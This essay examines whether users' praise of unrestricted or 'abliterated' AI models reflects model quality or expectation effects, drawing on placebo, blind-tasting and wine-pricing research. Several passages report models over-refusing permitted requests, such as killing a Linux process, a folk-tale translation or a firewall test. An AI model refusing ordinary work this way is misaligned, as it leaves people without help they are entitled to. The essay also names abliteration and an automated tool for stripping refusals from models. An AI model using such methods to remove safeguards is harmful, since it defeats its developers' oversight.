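# How Expectations Distort User Judgments of AI Model Quality and Authenticity

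## The claim that unrestricted models are better, and the terms needed to test it

An unrestricted AI model is a language model that its maker or users present as having fewer refusals or content limits than usual. A refusal is a reply in which a model declines all or part of a request. The standard model is the ordinary released version that people compare with the unrestricted one. Some companies release models with few limits. Other unrestricted models start as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and someone outside the company then removes the refusals through further training or by editing the parameters. Users can also prompt an unmodified model to play a persona that answers more freely.

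Unrestricted models have become easy to find. One popular editing method, "abliteration", alters a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A tool named Heretic can abliterate a model automatically in a few minutes.

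Many people who use unrestricted models say the models answer more requests and are also smarter, more creative, more honest or more real. Part of that impression may come from the model and part from what users believe about it. Researchers who test medicines, wines and violins also have to separate these two influences, and their methods apply to AI as well.

### What users say

In the Hugging Face discussion *abliterated version works better, wait, what?*, zekses compared an abliterated copy of a model with an ordinary copy and wrote that the abliterated one "seems to be outputting more natural results". Another user replied that this was surely the point of removing restrictions. This explanation did not satisfy zekses, who had noticed the improvement "even in scenarios where censorship theoretically shouldn't be happening".

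Others make the claim in general terms. In a Hacker News discussion of *Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, 2025), the commenter erwin-co asked why nobody makes a completely raw, uncensored model, since it would seem more "intelligent". Another, behnamoh, argued that alignment (training that fits a model's behaviour to its developer's intentions) makes models less creative, much as people grow cautious when others restrict what they may say.

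The strongest version of this claim concerns honesty and authenticity. In *ChatGPT Just Suddenly Broke Free From Its Training...?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described pressing a writing assistant about whether it had emotions. It first gave formulaic denials, but then its tone changed, and the user judged it "more thoughtful, more honest about its uncertainties, and paradoxically more trustworthy". On this account, the training meant to make the model safe had been making it less authentic.

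Some users' claims that unrestricted models are better need no psychological explanation, because a model that does a task is more useful for that task than one that refuses it. KagiFeedbackDuder, who uses the AI assistant of the search company Kagi, reported meeting a refusal a few times a week. One request was for a disguised version of a classic cross-site scripting attack, which slips code into a web page, to test a firewall at work. Every model on the service except DeepSeek blocked it, though the user said any software engineer could write the code by hand in minutes. A commenter on mlin4589's article could not get OpenAI's models to translate a folk tale in which a wolf eats some young goats. Michigan Public quoted security specialists who see legitimate uses for models without guardrails, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

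The advantage applies only to requests that the standard model would have refused. Someone who tests firewalls twice a week and writes emails the rest of the time has a good reason to keep an unrestricted model available, but so far no reason to think that it writes better emails. zekses reported an improvement on requests that the standard model would also have answered, and that claim needs testing.

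### How training produces a chat model and its refusals

Developers build a chat model in stages. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert describes the first stage as training the model solely to predict what comes next in trillions of words and word fragments from the web, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues text. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida. A model with further training gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped.

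That further training begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer shows the model many examples of requests with suitable answers. Preference training follows. A person, or an AI judge, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the records of these choices are preference data. From them the developer trains a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r. The scores have to fit the choices by this rule:

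P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is 50%; if A's score is two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies get high scores, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs.

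The scores are a stand-in for quality. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a pair is only better than the other, and both may be wrong. If a developer pushes too hard for high scores, the model can become wordy or flattering, or start to refuse reasonable requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

Most refusals come more directly from safety training, in which developers give the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to connect refusal with the harmful content, but also with whatever else was in the request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help to create a fake testimonial video. The deceit is the harmful part, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model may later refuse harmless requests that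 contain those phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the same mistake with a model that declines to explain how to blow up a balloon because the wording resembles a question about blowing up a house.

The developer decides which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a written specification with a small set of hard rules that users cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Under this specification, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write one without first requiring the user to justify the venture. The developer also decides how a model refuses. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse. With GPT-5, it began to penalise unsafe replies and reward safe ones for their helpfulness,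 so the model may now give a partial answer to a doubtful request and suggest alternatives.

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) distinguishes three sources of limits on a model: the developer's selection of text for training the base model, later training on preferences and guidelines, and controls that act while the model is running. These controls include hidden instructions placed ahead of the conversation and separate filters that block requests or replies. A person who downloads an abliterated model and runs it at home avoids both the company's filters and the trained refusals. The model can then give answers it would have withheld, but it still lacks facts that were missing from its original training text.

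### Three claims that users run together

"Unrestricted models are better" can mean that the outputs are better, that users can tell the difference, or that the unrestricted version is the authentic one. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

To test whether unrestricted models produce better outputs, evaluators can compare the text itself. They can check answers to math and coding problems, but essays and conversations require readers' judgment, which readers can give without knowing which model wrote the text. The result may vary by task, since a model that writes livelier fiction isn't necessarily better at arithmetic.

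Finding out whether users can perceive a difference between the models requires a discrimination test, which measures whether people can tell two things apart rather than which they prefer. A model could make fewer errors without anyone noticing in ordinary use. A user could also identify the unrestricted model from one answer to a question that the standard model always refuses, even if the rest of its replies were no better.

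Authenticity is harder to define because it concerns what a language model is. The user on OpenAI's forum pictured training as a straitjacket on a real character underneath. A popular drawing from December 2022, whose history Lambert traces in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, expresses a similar idea. It shows the base model GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the chat version as the same monster holding up a small smiling mask. Lambert then asks what the later training does. It might conceal a stable agent, select one persona from the many that the model can produce, or construct a default persona in a system that has no single self.

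It makes sense to speak of setting the real agent free only if training conceals one. *stop calling it jailbreaking chatgpt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that picture. A model has learned from kind, hateful, careful and reckless texts, and can produce text like any of them. Preference training makes the careful assistant the usual result. A user who steers around it gets a different mask, "in no way more 'true' than previous one". Robert_AIZI went further in March 2023 and asked, in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, whether there is any single coherent entity inside. The writer Gwern objected that masks do not compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That objection is fair, but it does little to support the user on OpenAI's forum. Gwern also observed that jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's limits, often work by swapping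 one persona for another. A user who has "freed" a chatbot may well be talking to another mask, even if there is something behind the masks.

Another reason for doubt is that an abliterated chat model keeps its instruction tuning and most of what preference training taught it, so it still answers questions like a chat model. The base model is the closest thing to a raw model. Commenters on the article by mlin4589 were divided about base models. One reported that enthusiasts consider them substantially smarter, but added that getting useful work out of them takes unusual skill.

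"More honest" is especially ambiguous because it can express either the claim about outputs or the claim about authenticity. People can check whether a model makes fewer false statements, but to show that it has stopped hiding what it really thinks, they would first have to establish that it was hiding something.

### Separating the model from the label

Suppose a man keeps supermarket coffee in one jar and an expensive brand in another. He rates the supermarket coffee 5 out of 10 and the expensive one 8. One day his daughter fills the expensive brand's jar with supermarket coffee, and he rates it 7. The jar raised his rating of the same coffee by two points. The remaining point is the difference between his ratings of the two coffees when both came from the expensive brand's jar.

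For AI models, the two points correspond to the label effect, which is the part of a rating difference caused by the name or description attached to a model or text. The one point corresponds to the model effect, which is the part caused by the outputs themselves, with the label held constant. Blinding means keeping raters from knowing which option they are judging. The daughter would have blinded him if she had poured both coffees into plain cups without saying which was which.

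An expectancy effect is a change in a person's experience, behaviour or rating caused by what they expect, with the thing itself held constant. Medical researchers study it with inert pills. It is broader than a label effect because the expectation need not come from a name. Lambert mentions that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, now that they associate slow replies with reasoning. Expectations also change what people do. The man with the coffee may leave out the sugar when he thinks he has the good jar, and then he is drinking something different.

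A user who switches to an unrestricted model changes the model and their own belief about it at the same moment. Write R for a rating, with a capital letter for the model (U for unrestricted, S for standard) and a small letter for the label that the user sees. The user's experience supplies the left-hand side of this equation and nothing else:

R(U, u) − R(S, s) = [R(U, u) − R(S, u)] + [R(S, u) − R(S, s)]

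The first bracket is the model effect and the second is the label effect. With the coffee, 8 − 5 = (8 − 7) + (7 − 5), and we can separate the two effects only because the daughter supplied the 7. Without it, the three-point gain could come entirely from the coffee or entirely from the jar. With a model, the same gain could even be a model effect of five points minus a label effect of two, if the user distrusts anything labeled uncensored. Longer use or more users won't separate the effects if every user knows which model they have, because their reports measure only the total difference on the left-hand side.

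The improvement surprised zekses, which suggests that this user did not firmly expect ordinary replies to get better. But zekses knew which copy was running, and a vague sense that uncensored models are better may be enough to sway a close judgment. Chance could also explain the improvement, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, and a few good ones in a row prove little. Abliteration may also have really improved the model. Another participant wondered whether it happens to remove some of the model's "circular tendencies".

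In the post on OpenAI's forum, the user brought their belief into the conversation. Just before the model's tone changed, the user asked whether there was not "even a subtle uncertainty" behind its denials. The model replied that this "subtle uncertainty has always been there". The user took this as a confession, though the model was repeating the user's own phrase. The outputs did change, so a blinded reader might well notice a difference between the early and late replies, but the questions had changed too. A fair comparison would need to put the same questions to both versions and hide their names. To measure the label effect separately, researchers can show each model's replies under each label, in a two-by-two design.

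## What placebo research shows about expectations

Patients who take a painkiller usually know it is a painkiller, just as people who try a new AI model usually see its label. To separate the drug's effect from the effect of the patients' belief, medical researchers give some patients a placebo, an inert treatment that looks like the real one. *Justice for Placebo* (Knezevic, Sic and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to a trial of cold vaccines in the 1930s.

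### How expectations act

In 1985 the psychologist Irving Kirsch proposed that placebos work through response expectancies, which are expectations about one's own involuntary reactions, such as feeling less pain after a pill. *Patients’ Expectations Regarding Medical Treatment* explains that Kirsch distinguished these from stimulus expectancies, which concern something outside the person, such as earning money for a task. Response expectancies tend to confirm themselves, as *Placebo From an Enactive Perspective* notes. Expecting rain has no influence on the weather, but a person who expects to feel calmer may feel calmer for that reason alone. Likewise, someone who expects an AI model to solve an equation can be plainly wrong, but someone who expects to find its conversation deeper is predicting their own reaction, and the prediction can help bring it about.

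Expectations can come from instructions or from experience. Researchers create them from experience through conditioning, in which they give a real treatment several times and then replace it with an inert one without telling the participants. *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* reports that this produces robust and long-lasting placebo effects in healthy volunteers. *Classical Conditioning as a Distinct Mechanism of Placebo Effects* describes a dispute between Kirsch, who saw conditioning as only a way of teaching people what to expect, and others who treat it as a separate mechanism.

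*How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) describes an experiment that suggests new instructions can reverse some placebo effects but not others. The experimenters first gave people a painkiller, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, or a drug that affects cortisol and growth hormone. After several days, they told half of each group that a new treatment would have the opposite effect, then gave everyone a placebo. The new instructions reversed the placebo effects on pain and movement but did not change those on the hormones.

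Expectations also change how people perceive what happens to them. In an experiment by Atlas and colleagues, volunteers learned that one signal came before mild heat on the skin and another before strong heat. The experimenters then sometimes delivered the same medium heat after either signal. Volunteers reported 20% less pain when it followed the signal for mild heat. Other work that Atlas reviews found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits a belief. A mistaken expectation can persist this way, because it changes the sensation, which the person then counts as evidence for the expectation.

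People in experiments may also want to help the researcher. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, reports that casual acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" Orne's group also looked for a task so pointless that participants would abandon it. They gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, and told them to keep working, but the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Even when a card told participants to tear up each finished sheet, they continued for hours and later explained that they thought the task was an endurance test. These trials were informal, with three or four people in a group, but they show how far some participants will go to cooperate.

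Orne concluded that participants try to work out what a study is for and then to be a "good subject" who supports its hypothesis. He called the cues they use the study's demand characteristics. These cues can come from rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought that people mostly respond to these cues without consciously deciding to comply. If the hypothesis is too obvious, they may even bias their responses against it in an effort to be honest.

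Questionnaire answers look the same whether a response expectancy has changed what a person feels or demand characteristics have changed only what the person reports.

### Separating a drug from the belief about it

The balanced placebo design crosses what people receive with what researchers tell them. Researchers first assign participants at random to the drug or to an inert substitute. They then tell half of each group that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are not. This produces four groups:

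| | Receives the drug | Receives the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Told it is the drug | Drug and belief | Belief alone |
| Told it is inert | Drug alone | Neither |

Comparing the columns measures the effect of the drug, and comparing the rows measures the effect of the belief. The design requires researchers to lie to two of the four groups, a problem that *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* examines.

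*Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) recounts how Marlatt, Demming and Reid introduced the design to alcohol research in 1973. Most people then assumed that alcohol's physical effect on alcoholics made them lose control of their drinking. The team assigned both alcoholics and social drinkers to the four groups and disguised the alcohol so that nobody could taste whether it was there. Each participant compared three drinks and rated them on words such as "sweet" and "strong", but the researchers were really measuring how much people drank, which made it hard for anyone to be a good subject in Orne's sense.

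How much participants drank depended on whether they believed the drinks contained alcohol, not on whether the drinks actually did. The difference was larger among the alcoholics. Dozens of later studies found that belief also influences many of the social effects of drinking, including aggression, humour and anxiety, but impairment on motor and memory tasks depends mostly on the amount of alcohol. A direct replication with dependent drinkers reproduced the original result, though in severely dependent drinkers the alcohol itself did predict craving.

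With four groups, researchers can also check whether the effects of the drug and the belief add up. Suppose a drug taken unknowingly lowers pain by two points and belief alone lowers it by one. If the effects add, people with both should improve by three points. If they improve by five, the extra two points are an interaction, which arises only when the drug and the belief occur together. In an ordinary trial, researchers subtract the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's, which assumes no interaction. Atlas and colleagues found that this assumption held for pain with remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. In another team's study of lidocaine, expectations changed pain only in people who had received the drug. Similarly, when users compare AI models, the model effect measured under the label "unrestricted" may differ from the model effect under the label "standard".

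In the open-hidden design, every patient receives the real treatment. In the open condition a clinician tells the patient that it is starting, and in the hidden condition the infusion begins without the patient's knowledge. Any difference in relief between the two conditions comes from knowing about the treatment. *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease* (2004) calls this difference the placebo component of the treatment, even though no patient receives a placebo.

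Knezevic and colleagues describe one such study of 42 patients recovering from chest surgery. All received identical morphine infusions. An hour later, those who knew about the morphine reported less pain than those who did not. The researchers then stopped the infusions, openly for one group and secretly for the other. Pain rose more steeply in the patients who knew the infusions had stopped, and by the tenth hour 14 of them had asked for more morphine, compared with six in the other group. The researchers also gave a sedative to 30 anxious patients after surgery. Anxiety fell within two hours in those who knew about the drug and did not change in the others.

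*Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate* reports a longer study in which 46 patients with social anxiety disorder took the same dose of the antidepressant escitalopram for nine weeks. The psychiatrist told one group the truth and told the other that their capsules held an "active placebo" that only imitated escitalopram's side effects, so patients who noticed side effects had no reason to suspect the real drug. Both groups improved, by 2.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) in the informed group and 1.13 in the deceived group. Half of the informed patients improved to a clinically significant degree, compared with 14% of the deceived patients. However, the patients rated their own symptoms, and those who thought they were on a placebo had reason to report little change.

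The size of the effect depends on what people believe. In one experiment described in *Reframing pain*, knowing that a remifentanil infusion had begun doubled the drug's effect on volunteers' pain. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers falsely said they had stopped the drug, according to *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia*. Yet *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* found no difference in relief between people who were certain they were receiving remifentanil and people who thought they had a 50% chance. A moderate belief that the treatment is real may be enough to produce most of the benefit.

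### A changed experience or a changed report

Some of the best evidence that expectations change the experience itself comes from blocking the body's own painkillers. In *Response variability to analgesics* (2001), Amanzio, Pollo and colleagues found that four different painkillers worked less well when patients didn't know they were being injected. When the team openly injected one of them, the non-opioid ketorolac, together with naloxone, which blocks opioids, the advantage of the open injection disappeared. The result makes sense if knowing about the injection had caused the body to release its own opioids. It is harder to explain by a wish to please the researcher, which naloxone should not affect.

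Expectations can also change how much medicine patients request. Pollo, Amanzio and colleagues (2001) gave surgical patients an inert drip for three days and let them request a real painkiller, buprenorphine, as needed. Patients who were told nothing about the drip relieving pain used 11.55 mg. Those who thought it might be a painkiller used 9.15 mg, and those told it certainly was one used 7.65 mg, about a third less than the first group. All three groups had the same pain relief. Patients might change a pain rating slightly to be agreeable, but they are less likely to cut back on painkillers for three days after an operation.

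The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. Atlas describes the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of brain activity that tracks the processing of painful stimuli. Placebos lower the pain people report but don't affect this pattern. People may only be saying they hurt less, or placebos may act on later stages, such as how much the pain bothers someone. Atlas points out that a scan cannot be used to overrule a person's own account of a subjective experience. Unlike placebos, cues that predict mild or strong heat can alter the pattern.

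There is no check on judgments of AI writing as direct as naloxone is for placebo pain relief. A reader who says an essay feels more honest under one label than under another may have experienced it differently or may only have answered differently. Both are label effects, but a reader who did enjoy the essay more will be harder to persuade to change that judgment.

### Placebo against no treatment

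Many people in placebo groups improve, but some of them would have improved anyway. Suppose a person's back pain drifts between 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale. They are most likely to see a doctor and join a trial when it is at 7, and the next reading will probably be lower whatever the doctor gives them. This is an example of regression to the mean, which means that when people are selected for an extreme measurement, their next one tends to be closer to the average. Some illnesses also get better on their own. *The Placebo and Nocebo Responses in Clinical Trials in Inflammatory Bowel Diseases* therefore separates the placebo response, which is all the improvement in a placebo group, from the placebo effect, which is the part caused by expectations and learning.

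Knezevic and colleagues report that a blood marker of inflammation fell in rheumatoid arthritis patients after placebo injections, and they suggest that placebos may act on the inflammation. That evidence is weaker if the patients joined the study during a flare-up, because the marker might then have fallen without any injection. This pattern, called regression to the mean, can also mislead AI users. Someone who switches models after an unusually bad run of replies would probably get better replies next, even if the "new" model were the old one under another name.

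Separating a placebo's effect from spontaneous improvement requires a group that receives no treatment. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) used trials with three groups (no treatment, placebo and active treatment) to separate the sources of improvement. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche had already compared placebo with no treatment across medicine. Their first review, in 2001, covered 114 trials and found no powerful placebo effects in general. *Is the placebo powerless?* (2004) added 52 trials, and their later Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, had results from 202 trials of 60 conditions.

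In trials that measured outcomes on a scale, patients given a placebo reported being better off than untreated patients by 0.26 standard deviations. This means the average placebo patient did better than roughly 60% of untreated patients, where 50% would mean no effect. When an observer recorded the outcome, the difference was only 0.13. The observer-reported effect was larger when the measurement needed the patient's cooperation. In trials with yes-or-no outcomes, placebos reduced the chance of a bad result by about 7% whether patients or observers did the reporting, and neither the patient-reported nor the observer-reported reduction was clearly different from zero.

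Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche concluded that placebos have no important clinical effects in general, though they can influence what patients report, especially about pain and nausea. They found it difficult to distinguish these effects from biased reporting. Untreated patients know they are untreated, so comparisons between placebo and no treatment are not blinded. Only 16 of the trials they reviewed had a low risk of bias.

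Placebo researchers have several replies. Finniss, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) maintain that placebo effects are genuine psychobiological events, and the naloxone result supports this view. Knezevic and colleagues describe further support from a study of 35 Parkinson's patients, in which scans showed the brain releasing dopamine after a placebo. Patients who thought they had a 75% chance of getting the real drug released the most dopamine, more even than those who thought they were certain to get it. Meissner, Distel and Mitzdorf, in *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters*, argue that a broad category of "objective" outcomes mixes physical measurements, which placebos can change, with biochemical ones, which placebos cannot.

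Another reply, made in *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, is that patients in these trials typically know they have only a 50% chance of getting the real drug, which may weaken the expectation under study. Consistent with this, the Cochrane review found larger placebo effects in trials that did not tell patients they might get a placebo. The review also found that pooling so many different trials was questionable. For pain, four similar acupuncture trials showed an effect of 0.68 standard deviations, while three other trials showed 0.13.

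Both sides can be right, because expectations can cause real changes in the body under favourable conditions even if the average placebo in the average trial does little. They also largely agree that self-reported outcomes are the most susceptible to expectations. Most claims that an unrestricted AI model is deeper or more honest are self-reports.

### When participants work out what they have taken

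A placebo group is useful only while its members cannot tell that they are in it. Unblinding occurs when participants work out from clues such as side effects whether they received the drug or the placebo. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner et al., 2021) reports that participants in antidepressant trials guess correctly about 80% of the time. Blinding is practically impossible with a full dose of a psychedelic such as LSD, because few people would attribute hallucinations to a placebo. People who notice the drug then expect its benefits, while people who notice nothing may be disappointed. The resulting difference in their ratings can be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

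Microdosing ought to make blinding easier because the doses are too small to cause hallucinations. Users take roughly a tenth to a fifth of a normal psychedelic dose, one to three times a week. Many say it improves their mood and creativity. Like users of unrestricted AI models, they chose the product themselves and generally hope it works. In the study by Szigeti and colleagues, 74% of participants called themselves active advocates of psychedelic drug use.

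The researchers could not afford to run a large clinical trial, so they taught microdosers to set up their own placebo control at home. Participants put their own drug into opaque capsules and left identical capsules empty. They packed the capsules into eight weekly envelopes, four for microdose weeks and four for placebo weeks, and added a QR code to each. The microdose weeks also included some empty capsules. Participants then shuffled the envelopes and drew four, using a procedure that gave them an equal chance of four placebo weeks, four microdose weeks, or two of each. Every week they opened one envelope and scanned its code, so the researchers could identify what the capsules held without the participant knowing.

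Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished the four weeks of capsules and the tests that followed. Those who microdosed throughout improved in well-being, mindfulness and life satisfaction, and had fewer paranoid thoughts, much as microdosers usually report. The placebo group also improved on mindfulness and paranoia, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any psychological measure. The microdose group's advantage in well-being was 2.5 points on a scale with a range of 252. One participant opened the leftover envelopes, found that every capsule had been a placebo, and wrote to the researchers about having generated "a powerful 'altered consciousness' experience".

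Ratings on the day of a capsule first seemed to favour the drug. Participants reported better mood and more energy and creativity a few hours after a real microdose than after an empty capsule. But they had also guessed, each day, which one they had taken, and they were right 72% of the time. They knew from filling the capsules that about three in four were empty, and random guesses in those proportions would have been right about 62% of the time. Once Szigeti and colleagues took the guesses into account, most of the advantage disappeared:

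| Rating on the day | Microdose advantage in points | Advantage after accounting for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Energy | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Creativity | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Intensity of the drug | 12.5 | 3.4 |

Only the rating of the drug's intensity still differed significantly. The researchers also compared people who had taken the same kind of capsule but guessed differently about what was in it. In 21 of 22 such comparisons, those who believed they had taken a microdose gave significantly better ratings. On tests of cognitive performance, neither the capsule nor the guess made a difference.

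These comparisons resemble the balanced placebo design, except that participants formed their own beliefs. They recorded each guess after rating their mood, so a person who felt cheerful may have concluded that the capsule was real. If microdoses do lift mood, some people will have guessed correctly because they felt better, and adjusting for the guess will have removed part of a true effect. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the questions prevents a firm causal conclusion. In their favour, 86% of participants who finished said they had been wondering about the capsule before anyone asked, and most of those who guessed correctly credited bodily and perceptual sensations rather than feeling better. The comparison between the original groups, which does not depend on the guesses, also showed no significant psychological benefit.

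In a blind comparison of AI models, a refusal could reveal which model a rater is judging, much as a bodily sensation can reveal to a trial participant that they received the drug. Raters would then score the remaining replies knowing, or thinking they know, which model wrote them. If researchers ask raters to guess the model only after scoring, they cannot be sure, as in drug trials, whether the guess influenced the score or the reverse.

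## What blind tasting and listening tests show

Tasting tests are easier to blind than drug trials because a researcher only has to pour the drink into a plain cup. They are also more like comparing two AI models, where a user tries each one and says which is better. Some tests measure how a name or a price changes people's ratings, and others measure whether people can tell two products apart at all.

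### Telling two products apart

In 1964 Allison and Uhl published an influential experiment on beer. According to the magazine Money (2014), they gave a few hundred volunteers five popular brands of lager and compared ratings of the beer with and without labels on the bottles. The volunteers seemed unable to taste differences among the brands without labels, but they rated the same beers differently when the bottles were labeled. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people saw among the brands came mainly from marketing.

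Fifteen years later, Uhl and a new colleague criticised the original method in *Allison and Uhl Revisited* (Uhl and Mauser, 1979). They argued that rating beers one at a time is a poor way to find out whether people can tell them apart. A drinker who gives two beers the same score may have noticed no difference, or may have noticed a clear difference and liked both equally.

Uhl and Mauser instead gave 240 students pairs of beers drawn from nine brands. Each student first compared three unlabeled pairs, described as possible new products, and then three labeled pairs. Based on the students' judgments of similarity, the beers fell into a lighter group and a heavier group, and only two brands were in different groups with and without labels. One was Olympia, an American beer that seemed heavier without its label. This fits the common belief in Canada, where the students lived, that American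 beer is light. Labels also changed judgments of strength and body, but not of bitterness or aftertaste, and they had no significant effect on which beer the students preferred. The preference result is less secure because only eight students in each condition judged any given pair.

Researchers use discrimination tests to measure directly whether people can tell two things apart. In a triangle test, the taster receives three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. Someone who notices no difference will still be right a third of the time. In an ABX test, which is common in audio research, the listener hears A, then B, then X, an unidentified repeat of one of them, and says which one X matches. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

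Suppose 30 tasters each do one triangle test. If none of them can taste a difference, about 10 should still answer correctly. The probability that exactly k of them do is:

P(k) = C(30, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(30−k)

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasters out of 30. The probabilities of 14 through 30 correct answers add up to 9.0%, and those of 15 through 30 add up to 4.3%. By convention, researchers call a result significant if guessing alone would produce one at least that high less than 5% of the time, so the panel needs at least 15 correct answers.

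A panel can produce a significant result even when most people can't taste the difference. If a share d of the tasters can taste it and the rest guess, the expected share of correct answers is d + (1 − d)/3. A score of 15 out of 30 would be expected if a quarter of the panel, about seven or eight tasters, could taste the difference. A panel can also miss a real difference. If one person in ten can taste it, a panel of 30 will reach 15 correct answers less than a fifth of the time.

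*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes two triangle tests of wine by Roman Weil. In one, tasters compared wines from a good and a bad year, and 41% found the odd one out. In the other, they compared a producer's regular and reserve wines, and 40% did. The formula above suggests that only about one taster in nine or ten could tell the wines apart, though one wine in each pair cost roughly ten times as much. Weil also found that the tasters who answered correctly were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine. By the same formula, however, more than two thirds of those tasters had guessed correctly by luck and would split evenly in any case, which weakens that finding.

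A discrimination test should come before a preference test. People who have to choose between two identical drinks will choose one, and many could give a reason. An even split in a preference test can therefore mean either that nobody can tell the drinks apart or that half the tasters like one and half like the other.

Almenberg, Dreber and Goldstein ran triangle tests in Portland, Oregon, with 138 people and three European lagers: Budvar, Heineken and Stella Artois. The brewing magazine Brauwelt reports that the tasters could not tell them apart, and that the researchers attributed brand loyalty to marketing and packaging. *Probably not the best lager in the world*, another experiment, found that young drinkers could not identify their favourite lager in a blind tasting, and that their ratings changed once they saw the bottles.

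These results are consistent with those of Uhl and Mauser, whose nine beers included light lagers and ales, because three pale lagers are much harder to tell apart. Whether people can tell beers or AI models apart depends on which ones they compare and, for models, on the task.

### What a brand or a price adds

In 2004 Samuel McClure, Read Montague and colleagues tested whether people preferred Coke or Pepsi, with 67 participants according to Scientific American's *Buy This*. Without labels, the participants split about evenly between the two drinks. The review *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* reports that their choices did not significantly match their stated preferences.

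The team then offered participants two cups of Coke, only one of which had a label. Lowenberg (2008), in *Neuro-Cola*, reports that they chose the labelled cup 73% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test with Pepsi, the label made no significant difference. A famous name is therefore not enough to produce a label effect, and any effect of the word "uncensored" would need to be tested.

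Brain scans suggested that the participants were drawing on memories of the brand. The hippocampus, which helps people recall facts and events, was more active when they knew they were drinking Coke. A later study, also described in the review, found that the Coke label did not change the preferences of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. In *Does Taste Matter?*, Kühn and Gallinat (2013) served a single mixture of colas under several brand names. A reward-related brain area responded more strongly to the mixture when it followed a strong brand name, especially in people who seldom drank cola. Kühn and Gallinat suggest that less experienced consumers may rely more on the brand.

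Price can work like a brand, because people expect expensive things to be better. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether expensive wine tastes better to people who don't know the price. Over 17 tastings, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines that cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew which wine was in the glass. The volunteers rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great" before discussing it with anyone.

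Volunteers without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheaper ones. The researchers' model predicted that they would rate a wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale than one that cost a tenth as much. For the roughly 12% of volunteers with some training, it predicted a rating seven points higher, though that result was not significant at the 5% level. Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Highly educated people and food and wine workers were probably overrepresented among the volunteers, but there is no obvious reason why that would hide a strong link between price and enjoyment.

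Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) did the reverse, changing the price while keeping the wine the same. Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* describes how 20 volunteers lay in a brain scanner and tasted three wines, believing there were five. Stanford University's *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008) explains that one wine appeared both at its real price of $5 and at $45, and another at its real price of $90 and at $10. The researchers said they were studying how tasting time affects flavour, so the volunteers had less reason to give the answers the researchers hoped for.

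The volunteers rated the same wine higher when they were told it cost more. Their scans also showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area that tracks how pleasant an experience is. When they later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest one best.

The researchers differed over how much this proved. Baba Shiv, one of the team, said price "can actually affect real quality". Antonio Rangel, another member, said the increased brain activity was the only firm finding. He found it hard to believe that the volunteers' experience had not changed, but acknowledged the team had no hard evidence that it had.

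Neither the cola experiment with labelled and unlabelled cups nor the comparison of high and low prices shows whether a good label raises ratings or a bad one lowers them. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, gave 30 people identical wines under different prices and had them taste the wines again a week later with no price. The average ratings were:

| Price shown | Rating |
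|---|---|
| €18 | 5.21 |
| None | 5.03 |
| €3 | 4.19 |

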